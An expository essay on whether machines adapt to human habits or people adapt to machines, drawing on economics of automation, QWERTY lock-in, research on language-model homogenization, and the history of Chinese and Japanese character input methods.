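# Whether machines adapt to human practices or humans adapt to machines

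## The question and the kinds of evidence

Machines often cannot handle the way people write, name, file or drive. Engineers can then improve the machine, or people can change what they do to suit it. Which of these happens, and how often, is an old question about technology. Artificial intelligence has revived it, because a number of writers now expect AI to make language, government offices and culture more uniform.

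The economist Tyler Cowen expected people to do much of the changing. He made the argument in a 2013 interview with Eric Barker's blog, Bakadesuyo, titled *Which Job Skills Will Be Most Important In The Coming Years?*, around the time of his book *Average Is Over*. The more we rely on smart machines, he argued, the more reason we have to make "our environment simpler and in a way dumber and more literal", until we can describe it to a computer as completely as we can describe a chessboard. He expected roads to change so that driverless cars could use them. His everyday example was the telephone help menu. Callers dislike pressing the buttons, but he thought they still get better service and a cheaper product than they did when companies hired operators. Cowen considered these changes a big plus, though he expected the world to look uglier.

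Cowen's forecast identifies an incentive and predicts that people will act on it. The incentive is real, since tidying a machine's surroundings often costs less than building a machine that can handle the mess. But people won't necessarily act on it, because customers might refuse the changes or a newer machine might handle the mess anyway. Cowen also gave no year by which the roads should have changed, so it is hard to say when his forecast would have been wrong.

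### Three ways to settle a mismatch

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, set out the underlying choice in a 1960 chapter called "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes the chapter's central line: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." Langlois illustrates it with travel across North America. The early western explorers walked and climbed, because human legs can handle almost any ground. Railroad companies instead removed nearly all the variation in the ground, because a steam locomotive needs this to carry heavy loads at speed.

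Simon's "organism" could equally be a mechanism, and when the mechanism is a computer, much of its environment consists of people's habits. Take a web form that asks for a date of birth. If the programmer writes code that accepts the date however a customer types it, that is machine-side adaptation, because the machine has changed to fit what people already do. If the form rejects everything except eight digits in a fixed order, and customers learn to type eight digits, that is human-side adaptation. The railway comparison fails in one respect, because customers, unlike a hillside, have to be persuaded and can go to a competitor.

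In a third outcome, the practice and the machine both stay as they were, and an intermediary, either a person or a program, translates between them. For the web form, this could be a clerk who listens to the customer over the phone and types in the eight digits. Langlois, borrowing from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, calls such people "buffers". His example is a professor who reads an essay exam and turns it into a letter grade for the registrar's office, so that students can keep writing essays and the registrar can keep filing letters. An input method is a software intermediary that turns keystrokes into characters the keyboard does not have.

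Someone has to pay the clerk who acts as intermediary, and most of the essay's content never reaches the registrar. Langlois treats buffers as another way to shield a rigid system from variation, which would put them on the environment side of Simon's choice. That makes sense for explaining how factories work, but when the question is whether people had to change, it helps to distinguish the student who still writes an essay from the customer who has learned to type eight digits.

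Mixed outcomes are common. Henry Ford's assembly line depended on identical cars. In Langlois's account, the computer maker Dell used computers to handle variety cheaply, so buyers could choose among many processors, drives and amounts of memory. Dell's production system was far more flexible than Ford's, but buyers still could not get a part that was not on its menu. Cowen's help menu is also a mixed case when its last option still leads to a human operator.

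### Shift and narrowing

Forecasts about uniformity require a second distinction, between shift and narrowing, and missing it causes much confusion. A shift is a change in the average of a practice, while narrowing is a decrease in the differences between people or groups. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose ten writers average 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 29 words per sentence. In one scenario, every writer's sentences get four words longer. In another, each writer moves halfway towards the group's average, which stays the same.

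| | Words per sentence, ten writers | Average | Gap between longest and shortest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 27, 29 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Shift, no narrowing | 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25, 27, 29, 31, 33 | 24 | 18 | 33 |
| Narrowing, no shift | 15.5, 16.5, 17.5, 18.5, 19.5, 20.5, 21.5, 22.5, 23.5, 24.5 | 20 | 9 | 8.25 |

The last column gives the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and the usual measure of spread. In the second row, everybody writes differently from before, but they differ from each other exactly as much as they did. In the third, a researcher who looked only at the average would report no change. A shift can also come with more difference between people, though the table doesn't show this case. If only the five wordiest writers add four words, the average rises to 22 and the variance to 57.

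Real findings also divide into shifts and narrowing. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted podcast conversation after its release. This shift doesn't show whether the speakers came to sound more like one another, since some may have picked up "delve" while others did not. Dehghani (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, reports narrowing. When AI systems polish and rewrite people's texts, the core content survives, but the variance in writing complexity falls by 21 to 50 percent. Because variance is based on squared distances, this means the typical writer's distance from the average shrinks by about 11 to 29 percent.

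Narrowing also has to be measured one feature at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studies Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given set of data. These programs often need a "random seed", a number that starts the random-number generator, and almost any number will do. After ChatGPT's release, competitors converged rapidly on 42, which was already a programmers' convention and which AI assistants seem to have reinforced. Yet the paper concludes that shared tools may standardize how people express and assemble their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. Measuring only the seeds would therefore have shown homogenization that may not extend to strategies.

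### Three forecasts about AI

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Repeating that step produces essays and conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

One forecast is that people who write with help from the same few AI models will come to write, and perhaps reason, alike. Another is that offices that run on AI will make officials and the public fit every case into the software's categories. A third is that art and ideas will drift towards a common average as new models learn from the output of earlier ones.

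In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in detail that language models could make human language more uniform. Prediction favours probable continuations, so rare expressions and unusual styles tend to drop out of what a model writes. Users then absorb the model's habits into their own prose, which goes back into general circulation. They argue that the resulting average leans towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and well-placed groups. They write that the models "risk standardizing language and reasoning", but the phrase gives no date or size for the effect, so this forecast, like Cowen's, is hard to disprove.

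It also differs from Cowen's in its mechanism. Cowen's caller presses buttons because the menu can process nothing else. A person who writes with ChatGPT doesn't have to adapt in this way, because the model handles misspellings and half-finished sentences well enough. If that person's prose changes, it is because they have borrowed from the model's. People do still accommodate machines in Cowen's sense, and Sourati and colleagues cite research in which people softened their accents for voice assistants. But the two mechanisms could well have opposite trends as machines improve, since people would have less reason to simplify what they do for a machine but more reason to use it all day, and so more to borrow.

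Writers on bureaucracy disagree about whether people will adapt to machines or machines to people. Crooked Timber's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) treats bureaucracy and computation as two forms of the power to classify. States sorted people into categories to make society "legible", the political scientist James Scott's word for it, and in time reordered society to reflect the categories. If AI extends that history, people will keep fitting themselves to the categories. GovInsider's *Vibe coding as the unexpected AI tool to overhaul government bureaucracy* predicts the reverse. Since computers now process ordinary language, an entrepreneur should be able to found a company without learning how the ministries fit together, with the software acting as an intermediary.

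*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI redistributes discretion, an official's freedom to judge a case individually, among levels of government, professions and citizens, rather than simply removing it. This argument fits neither forecast neatly. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing of its proposed mechanisms to later case studies. The two forecasts and this account could each be right about different offices.

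*Dream machine* (2026) presents a stark version of the culture forecast. It argues that as AI-made material fills the web, models train on each other's output and lose the "tails" of the distribution, meaning the rare and idiosyncratic things that people make, until the result is a "technological monoculture". This collapse happens in the models first, so the forecast comes true only if human culture follows. It also depends a good deal on how much fresh work people continue to produce and how much of it reaches the models, since the paper itself treats that work as what maintains variety.

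No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Word counts from speech or print can show that usage has shifted. They can also show that people's usage has become more alike, if the researcher compares individuals and doesn't just average them. But they leave the cause open to dispute. An experiment can establish the cause for a few hundred volunteers over a short time. Simulations work out what would happen if people copied one another in some assumed way. Legal and administrative records show what officials required, which may differ from what people did. For changes that take decades, the main evidence is case histories, which need the most careful handling because they make good stories and are easy to accept without checking.

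### How to judge a case history

Four questions separate useful cases from anecdotes: whether anyone wrote down the forecast beforehand, who changed, who paid for the change, and whether people later undid it.

Simon's record shows why forecasts need to be in writing. In 1960 he wrote that duplicating the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities was not far off, and that it would be surprising if it took more than a decade. It had not happened by the end of the 1970s. Langlois reports that in a 1994 interview with the magazine *Omni*, Simon said all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which was off by only a factor of four. Anyone can check that claim against the 1960 text. The text also counts in Simon's favor, because on Langlois's reading he predicted there that automation would move people out of assembly work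 and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service. Langlois thinks that part held up remarkably well. A simplification forecast, then, is a *dated, written* prediction that people will simplify a practice because machines need it. Cowen's qualifies, since he linked to the interview on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in the September 2013 post *My interview with Eric John Barker*.

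Asking who changed keeps us from attributing a change to "society" as a whole. If a few hundred clerks learned a code and everyone else carried on as before, the clerks were intermediaries and the public did not adapt. Who bore the burden is a separate question, because those people may not be the ones who chose the change. Railroad companies chose to lay track and bought the rails themselves, but when a company installs a phone menu, it saves the operators' wages while its callers spend extra time. Cowen would answer that the callers get some of that back in lower prices. That may be right, but a case history should establish it before anyone calls the change a success.

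The last question, about reversal, separates a lasting simplification from a stopgap. Suppose callers learn a menu, and ten years later the company replaces it with a program that understands ordinary speech. A historian who stopped after five years would correctly record that people adapted to the machine, and one who looked after fifteen would correctly record that the machine adapted to people.

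Even cases that pass all four questions make a poor sample, because they include only the ones somebody remembered. People retell failed forecasts that look silly in hindsight, which favours stories where the machine caught up. They tend to forget their own adaptations once these are complete. After a generation of typing dates as eight digits, hardly anyone recalls doing it differently or sees it as an adaptation. Machines' failures can be forgotten too. Langlois compares the bank's automated teller with the automat, a restaurant that served food from coin-operated compartments and failed in the 1950s to displace the waiter. People walk past cash machines every day but rarely have reason to think about automats. It is not obvious which way these distortions bias the sample overall.

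It helps to begin by collecting the predictions printed in some period and checking how each one turned out, including the dull ones. That sample has its own bias, since it includes only people who published predictions, and some of them had a machine to sell or a reform to promote.

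## Theory about which side gives way

Cowen assumed that if tidying a machine's surroundings helps the machine, somebody will do it. Economists have worked out in some detail when that is true. Their argument is about factories, where one owner controls both the machine and its surroundings, so it needs some changes before it applies to people's habits.

### Why it can pay to prepare the ground

A fast machine is usually fast because it repeats one sequence with few decisions, and anything outside that sequence stops it. Langlois imagines an assembly line with a square hole, which runs smoothly only if a square peg arrives every time. A faster line loses more output at each stoppage, so its owner has more reason to spend money keeping round pegs out.

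Most of the cost of changing an environment to suit a machine is paid once. A mile of railway track costs roughly the same to lay whether two trains a day use it or fifty, so the cost per trip falls as traffic grows. With very few trains, walking is cheaper. Pin making shows how large the gains from volume can be. The ten men in Adam Smith's pin workshop made about 48,000 pins a day, or just under 5,000 each. By Langlois's figures, one person minding 24 machines in 1980 made about six million a day. Langlois concluded from robotics research that it is "almost always cheaper" to change the environment than to build a machine that can adapt to a complicated one.

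Preparation never removes all the variation, and people have to deal with the rest. Ford's methods simplified the assembly worker's job, but they also surrounded that worker with more widely skilled people, from maintenance crews to managers, who handled whatever the line could not. Rigid production therefore needs flexible people around it to absorb the variation.

Langlois also separates variety that a designer can list in advance from variety that nobody foresaw. A machine can sort square, round and triangular pegs if its designer knew about all three, but a person has to deal with a whale on the conveyor belt. The same holds for habits. A programmer can list the common ways people write a date, but not everything a worried customer might type into a box marked "other".

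### Autor's two routes

The labour economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), considered the harder case of tasks whose rules nobody can state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A conventional programmer has to tell the computer every step, so a skill that people can't put into words is hard to automate. Autor saw two ways round this, which match Simon's choice between changing the surroundings and changing the mechanism.

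Autor called one approach to automation environmental control, which means changing the surroundings to suit the machine. Robots install windshields in car factories, where every frame arrives in the same position, but repair companies send technicians because each repair is slightly different. Cars need smooth paved surfaces, so Americans have paved a great deal of land. Roads, parking lots and other hard surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 states, roughly the area of Ohio, according to a figure Autor took from Wikipedia.

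His fullest example is the warehouse system of Kiva, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. In an ordinary warehouse, workers run and climb among the shelves to find each item. No robot of 2014 could do that at a sensible price. Kiva's engineers instead put the goods on uniform freestanding racks. Low motorized carts drove under the racks, lifted them slightly and carried them across a level floor to people standing at the edge, who did all the handling. Software told the stockers exactly where to place each item, and a laser pointer showed the packers which item to take.

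The warehouse workers changed how they worked, while the shoppers changed nothing and may never have heard of Kiva. A company that owns the building can use environmental control without involving the public. Autor cautioned that environmental control reduces the need for human flexibility but doesn't end it. He thought even Google's driverless car, an apparent exception to environmental control, was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks".

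The other route was machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from many examples. Autor's example was recognizing a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back misses some chairs, and a looser rule accepts tables. A learning program can avoid this by studying thousands of labelled pictures. But Autor found such systems inconsistent. IBM's Watson beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but in the same match it answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities. He also suspected that a program that learned only from appearances would have trouble identifying what a chair is for. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but a person can work out that it would make a bad seat.

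A reply on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, objected that Autor was inferring future limits from present ones. It also pointed out that engineers can combine the two routes by simplifying a place and then training machines on the data it produces. Both points have held up better than the doubts about machine learning, since models that take in pictures as well as text can now explain what is wrong with sitting on a traffic cone.

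### Comparing the costs

The railway argument seems to favour human-side adaptation whenever volume is high, but when people would have to change their habits, high volume can instead favour adapting the machine. A railway company levels a hill once and every later train benefits, whereas each person has to change a habit separately, so the total effort grows with the number of people.

Let N be the number of people who would have to change and c the average cost to each of them, counting the time spent learning and any lasting nuisance. Let F be the extra cost of building and running a machine flexible enough to leave them alone. Changing the people is the cheaper course when

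N × c < F

The numbers in the next table are invented. Time is worth $20 an hour in every row. Each warehouse worker needs ten hours of training, and each insurance customer needs six minutes to learn the codes that a rigid claims form requires. The customer numbers cover ten years.

| Invented case | People (N) | Cost to each (c) | Total for users (N × c) | Extra cost of flexible machine (F) | Cheaper course |
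|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 300 | $200 | $60,000 | $3 million | People change |
| Small insurer's customers | 600,000 | $2 | $1.2 million | $3 million | People change |
| Large insurer's customers | 2 million | $2 | $4 million | $3 million | Machine changes |

Learning to use the machine burdens each customer a hundredth as much as it burdens a warehouse worker, but the large insurer should still buy the flexible machine because the total burden across two million customers is large. Volume in the railway sense still matters through its effect on F. If the flexible machine is slower or more expensive to run, the owner bears that penalty on every item, so a busy warehouse has more reason to train its staff than to wait for a more flexible robot.

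A third option is to use an intermediary. Suppose a practised clerk can enter a claim in one minute and costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents a claim. If each customer claims once, the clerk costs both insurers less than either alternative. If each claims four times, the clerk costs $2 per customer, the same as teaching the customer the codes. Clerks therefore make the most sense for tasks that people do rarely.

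Individual customers can differ widely from the average c. Six minutes may be right for most, while someone who reads with difficulty needs an afternoon, and a few people may have claims that fit none of the codes.

### Who decides and who pays

Even when the costs are calculated correctly, people may not choose the cheaper option. The large insurer would pay the $3 million for a flexible machine, but its customers would bear the $4 million cost of a rigid one. The insurer notices their cost only as far as they complain or leave. If a quarter of it reaches the insurer this way, the insurer will compare $3 million with $1 million and keep the codes. Customers and company together are then $1 million worse off than they would have been with the flexible machine.

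Competition raises that share, and it falls when customers can't go elsewhere. An employer who trains its own staff pays their wages while they learn, so it bears nearly all of the cost. A company can also buy people's cooperation. If the small insurer gave each customer $3 off for learning the codes, the customers would be better off and the company would spend $1.8 million instead of $3 million. Cowen's phone menu is meant to be a bargain of this kind.

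The opposite mistake can occur when those who would have to change have nothing to gain. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes the small coal wagons that ran on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other private owners held the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large proportion of the small wagons were gone. These wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized the coal industry and the railways. Another historian had defended them as convenient for small deliveries, but later evidence suggested that few coal users benefited.

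### Falling costs and lasting habits

The costs on the two sides of the formula change at different rates. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. The time a person needs to learn a code has not fallen nearly as much. So even where changing people is cheaper today, a flexible machine will often become cheaper later.

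Suppose the price of the small insurer's flexible machine halves every two years, from $3 million to $1.5 million, then $750,000, then $375,000. A new insurer of the same size, opening in year four, would buy the machine for $750,000 rather than have its customers learn the codes at a cost of $1.2 million. But say that 400,000 of the existing insurer's 600,000 customers were there at the start and learned the codes straight away. Buying the machine can't undo the effort they have already made. It would save only the $400,000 cost of learning for the 200,000 people who join over the following ten years, so the existing insurer has no reason to buy until year six, when the price falls to $375,000. Its customers would go on using the codes for two years after the codes had stopped being the best choice for a new insurer.

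Economists call the extreme version of this "lock-in", and their standard example is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, from jamming. In the late 1880s typists began learning to touch-type, a method that developed on QWERTY machines. Three conditions then reinforced one another. A typist's skill was worth little without a matching machine. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each machine sold made QWERTY a better layout to learn. And once typists had learned a layout, they could not easily switch to another.

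By the 1890s rival designs had eliminated typebars, and with them the original reason for the QWERTY layout. Some of these machines had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Their makers could change the keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change layouts. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines gave in and offered QWERTY as an option. David wrote that it had become profitable "to adapt machines to the habits of men".

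But those habits had originally formed around a machine. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, used the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* to test how well different layouts would have suited an 1896 Remington typewriter. Letters on neighbouring typebars, the pairs most likely to jam, followed each other about once every 860 words with QWERTY, compared with every 14 words with an alphabetical layout and every 27 with the later Dvorak layout. Kay concludes that QWERTY was a good engineering solution and not an accident, although Sholes left no known record of his reasoning. Typists first learned a layout chosen to suit a machine, and a generation later new machines had to suit typists who already used it.

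Economists have mostly argued about whether this left the world with a bad keyboard. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from retraining typists on Dvorak covered the cost within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found the evidence for Dvorak very weak and judged QWERTY "about as good a design as any alternative". Puffert reports that they put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about ten. Puffert accepts their claim that retraining costs more than it returns, but notes that they never answered David's account of how the typing schools gave QWERTY its lead.

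That dispute matters less here than it does in economics. Even if QWERTY is as good as anything else, the makers of rival machines still gave way to people who could already type on it. And if it is ten percent worse, no typist gains much by switching alone, since most of the keyboards they come across will still be QWERTY. More generally, according to the online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, everybody sticks with the old technology unless the gain from the new one, discounted for being in the future, exceeds the cost of switching, even though all might have been better off with the new one.

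### Adjustment inside firms, and surrender

Inside firms, unlike in the cases so far, both sides usually adapt. In *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization* (1988), Dorothy Leonard-Barton studied how companies put new technology to use and described buyers modifying the equipment to suit the work while rearranging the work to suit the equipment. In *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability* (1991), she added that the larger the benefits a firm hopes for from a new system, the more it should expect to change itself, so a firm that wants only small savings can keep most of its habits.

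MIT Sloan Management Review's *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* reports that the effort to adjust often drops sharply after the first few months, as people come to take the technology and their habits around it for granted. Later problems set off new spurts of change. A clumsy workaround from the first month can therefore last for years without anyone weighing N × c against F.

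The British sociologist Harry Collins worries that people will give way to machines for reasons that have even less to do with weighing costs. In Collins (2018), *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that the danger from AI was that people would lose sight of its limits and submit to "stupid computers", which he called "the Surrender". One of his examples, recounted in Timms (2018), *Computer says*, was an airline's ticketing computer that would not accept "Harry" Collins and "Harold" Collins as the same person. Any clerk could have seen that they were, but a clerk cannot correct the mistake if the company lets the computer make the final decision.

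In *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Collins's book, Baum (2020) complains that Collins hardly develops the idea of surrender despite putting it in his title. Baum adds that Collins used none of the existing psychological research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer wrongly to computers. These criticisms are fair, since the book's examples show that surrender happens but give little idea of how often.

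Collins has had to change his argument as the machines have changed. He once thought that programs that learned from patterns in data would not master language without taking part in human society. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he allowed that language models learn language in a way much closer to the human one, though without a childhood in which to learn the difference between truth and lies. He now feared "their socialising us to align with them rather than vice-versa". *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) contrasts the way the models gather data with the way scientists build knowledge, and *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds. Better machines do not necessarily make surrender less likely, since people have more reason to defer to a program that is usually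 right, and less practice at noticing when it is wrong.

### Were machines bound to stay narrow?

Langlois expected machines to remain "idiots-savants", brilliant at one thing and useless at the rest. He argued that specialized machines are cheaper, so engineers would go on building them even if AI researchers learned how to build more general ones.

As of 2026, a single language model can translate a letter, write a computer program and make sense of a badly completed form. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) describes such models as moving into areas once seen as uniquely human, including reasoning. Langlois's claim was therefore wrong as a forecast of what companies would find it worthwhile to build.

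I think he was wrong about how the costs of flexibility are shared. He assumed an engineer would have to pay for flexibility again with each new task. A general model costs a great deal to train, but its developer can then sell it for thousands of different tasks. Like railway track, it is an expensive investment that pays off because it is used so much, except that the investment now goes into the machine. If a hundred insurers like those in the invented example shared one $3 million flexible machine, each would pay $30,000. At that price, even the small insurer would do better not to make its customers adapt.

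Much of the rest of Langlois's account still holds. Rigid systems still need something flexible around them, as he said, but it no longer has to be a person. A payroll program is still narrow, because a fixed procedure costs little to run and gives the same answer every time. A language model can now turn an employee's rambling email into the right entries for that program.

He had another reason to expect people to keep such work. Following Simon, he argued that even if computers became better than people at everything, it would make economic sense to use them where their lead was greatest and leave the remaining tasks to people. This holds as long as computing power is scarce enough that using it for one task means taking it from another, so the argument weakens as computing gets cheaper.

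### Predictions to check

These arguments yield several predictions that later evidence can support or contradict.

- Large publics who meet a machine only now and then, and can take their business elsewhere, will mostly keep their habits. Employees and trained specialists will do most of the changing. A whole population that gave up an established way of writing for a machine's sake would count against this.
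- People who cannot go elsewhere, such as taxpayers, will adapt more, even where a flexible machine would cost less overall.
- Simplification forecasts will fail more often the longer the change takes, because the machines get cheaper in the meantime. Simplifications that people complete quickly may well outlast the machines that required them.
- Once flexible machines are cheap, offices will ask the public for fewer codes and fixed formats, but many of the old formats will survive behind an intermediary.
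- If people's language moves towards the models' while the models get better at understanding everyone, the cost formula can't explain it. The deference that Collins fears might, and so might plain imitation.

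## Case histories of forecasts that writing would be simplified

If large populations mostly keep their habits, as the cost argument predicts, writing should be among the habits they keep longest, because everyone who can read has spent years learning one system. Chinese characters are a hard test of this prediction because an English typewriter needs only a few dozen keys, whereas full literacy in Chinese takes 4,000 to 4,500 characters, as the Beijing-based scholar David Moser (2024) estimates.

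### Who expected characters to disappear

Chinese reformers wanted to abolish characters long before computers existed, mainly to raise literacy. Moser estimates that 10 to 15 percent of Chinese people could read in 1900 and that the figure had hardly changed by 1949. In 1936 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that sooner or later "we will have to abandon characters altogether". The linguist John DeFrancis quotes the remark in *The Prospects for Chinese Writing Reform*.

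Mao retreated from replacing the characters once he was in power. His premier, Zhou Enlai, later explained that the government needed educated people to expand the schools, and that these people were firmly attached to the characters. The government simplified the shapes of many characters instead. In 1958 it also introduced pinyin, which spells Mandarin, the national standard language, in Latin letters. That year Zhou said pinyin would show pronunciation and promote Mandarin but would not replace the script, according to The World of Chinese's *The Failed Movement to Eradicate Chinese Characters* (2024).

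Machines gave the reformers another argument. *Creating the Chinese Computer* (Computer History Museum, 2024) describes a talk in which the Stanford historian Thomas Mullaney explained that engineers had designed the telegraph and the typewriter around English, and that people blamed the Chinese language for not fitting them. In 1980 a writer in the first issue of *Yuwen xiandaihua* ("Language Modernization"), a journal that favoured romanization, predicted that history would prove the computer to be the "gravedigger" of characters and the midwife of pinyin writing. The linguist Lü Shuxiang wrote that alphabetic writing could be mechanized and characters could not. *Blog post 7* (2016), the source for both statements, collected them to ridicule the reformers and may well have picked the most extreme.

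The 1980 prediction counts as a simplification forecast, but it set no deadline, so supporters could keep expecting it to come true. DeFrancis still did in about 2006. He thought pinyin might overtake characters in less than a generation with government support. Even if officials resisted, he expected computers and phones to reduce characters to the position of Latin in the West, perhaps in a century. He thought the Communist Party would more likely change its mind before then.

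Twenty years later, the forecast has not come true. Victor Mair, a sinologist who would welcome wider use of pinyin, acknowledged in the comments on the 2019 Language Log post *The impact of phonetic inputting on Chinese languages* that the vast majority of Chinese reading and writing is still in characters. The argument that literacy depended on simpler writing has also failed. China's illiteracy rate was under 3 percent by 2021, but The World of Chinese points out that illiteracy also fell in Hong Kong and Taiwan, which never simplified their characters.

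### What Unger argued about Japanese

Japanese mixes kanji, which are Chinese characters, with kana, two sets of signs that stand for syllables. It can also be spelled in roman letters. In the 1980s the Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation project, a programme to build computers with artificial intelligence. In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), the American linguist J. Marshall Unger criticized one of the hopes around the project, that enough computing power would remove the handicap of kanji.

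In *Japanese Orthography in the Computer Age* (1984), Unger wrote that engineers could easily build machines to store and print kanji, but that typing them was the obstacle. No method came close to the efficiency of touch typing, and he thought an efficient general-purpose one was unlikely. He suggested that Japan spend some of its AI money on persuading the public to accept roman letters wherever people needed to type quickly and accurately. *The Price of Tradition*, a chapter of his 1987 book, argues that this would cost next to nothing in hardware, since a native speaker could learn to spell Japanese in roman letters in a few hours. Unger did not predict that kanji would vanish. His January 1988 essay, *Computers and Japanese Literacy*, says that name lists and typesetting would still need them. The closest it comes to a forecast is that the Japanese would "have to add" roman letters to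 the scripts they already used.

In 1995, a critic pointed out that software for Chinese and Japanese existed. Unger replied in a letter, printed in Times Higher Education as *Character reference in Chinese reforms* (1995), that he had never said otherwise. He was arguing about the cost of kanji and who would bear it.

The electronics industry took the opposite view. In 1981 Uenohara Michiyuki, a senior vice-president of the computer maker NEC, said that "technology must be altered to fit the local culture". He expected computers that understood speech, which NEC hoped to sell, to turn Japan's disadvantage into an advantage.

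### How an input method works

Input methods were largely responsible for keeping Chinese characters in use on computers. To write 安全 ("safety"), for example, a typist enters its pinyin spelling, *anquan*, on an ordinary QWERTY keyboard. The input method looks up the spelling in its stored list of words and shows the matches in a small menu. The typist selects one, and the two characters replace the letters in the document.

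The weakness of this approach is ambiguity. The character 电, "electricity", is spelled *dian* in pinyin, but so are more than two dozen others, according to an article in the South China Morning Post. For decades engineers dismissed pinyin for that reason and preferred codes that describe a character's shape, with each key standing for certain strokes or components. The code for 电 is J-N-V in the Wubi system and L-W-U in the Cangjie system. Such a code leads to very few characters, often just one. Typists don't need to know how the character sounds, but they do need to memorize which shapes belong to which keys.

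A Shanghai engineer, Zhi Bingyi, came across a solution to pinyin's ambiguity while designing his shape-based code. He added a few dozen shortcuts for two-character words, such as A-Q for *anquan*. Many characters are pronounced *an* and many are pronounced *quan*, but few words combine the two sounds. So although pinyin was poor at identifying single characters, it could be good at identifying whole words if the computer had a large enough dictionary. Institutes, companies and individual enthusiasts built those dictionaries in the 1980s. One enthusiast, a doctor named Zhang Guofang, spent years going through about ten million characters of text.

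By the early 1990s, a popular operating system included a "Library of Connected Thoughts" that predicted the next character. After 联 ("connect") it might offer 合, making "united", and then 国, making "United Nations". Later programs used text collected over the internet from millions of users. The company Sogou reported that this raised its accuracy on long sentences from 62.5 to 84 percent. A typist can now enter *zhrmghg* to get the seven characters of "People's Republic of China", whose full pinyin spelling has 23 letters.

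China's education authorities had meanwhile tried to change the people instead of the machines. DeFrancis recounts that the State Education Commission recommended teaching children a code with more than 300 character components, in which "tree" was M-Y-C, but it never caught on. He also cites a survey article reporting that 97 percent of computer users in China preferred pinyin. Wubi took three or four months to master, and he says it survived mainly among professional typists. Around the turn of the century, the Tianjin engineer Liu still complained in *试论汉字编码的宏观要求及理想模式*, a paper on what a good character code would require, that ordinary users were lost among the rival systems and that many were putting off using computers.

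Pinyin won out over Wubi partly because children had already learned it at school as an aid to pronouncing characters, so new computer users had little more to learn. The learning term c in the formula was close to zero for pinyin and several months of practice for Wubi. The machine adapted to Chinese writing, but through a spelling system that the state had spent decades teaching for other reasons.

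### Yamada's typing research

Yamada Hisao and his colleagues at the University of Tokyo studied the typing of Chinese characters from the typist's side in the 1970s and 1980s. Unger (2024) reports in *Handling Chinese Characters on Computers* that they found the fastest systems used completely arbitrary codes of two or three keys per character. Codes whose keys reminded the typist of a character's shape or sound were no easier to learn. The important factor was giving the most common characters the easiest finger movements.

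A layout with 48 keys allows 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs of keystrokes, enough for the kana and the 1,945 kanji on the government's list for general use. Learning Yamada's 2,304 characters took roughly 1,000 hours, about as long as the average person takes to learn to touch-type English. In the 1940s the inventor Chung-Chin Kao had estimated that an operator could learn four-digit codes for 1,000 characters in three months, which Unger converts to about 520 hours.

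So a trained typist could copy Japanese after about as much practice as an English typist needs. At the $20 an hour used in the earlier invented examples, 1,000 hours of practice would cost $20,000 per person. A company might pay that for someone who types all day, but hardly anyone would pay it to write a few emails. Yamada's result shows how well specialists could do, so it doesn't refute Unger's doubts about a *general-purpose* system. According to Unger, Yamada himself agreed that most everyday computing did not need kanji.

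### What people gave up

Sound-based input favours people who speak the standard language. Someone who grew up speaking Cantonese or Shanghainese has to know Mandarin pronunciation to use pinyin input. Mullaney has described pinyin input as a tool of nation formation for the People's Republic, particularly now that preschoolers learn it. It is hard to say how much keyboards contributed to the spread of Mandarin, because the government was also promoting the language in schools and on television. Computers don't inherently require Mandarin for typing Chinese, since some input methods use Cantonese spelling and shape-based codes need no pronunciation.

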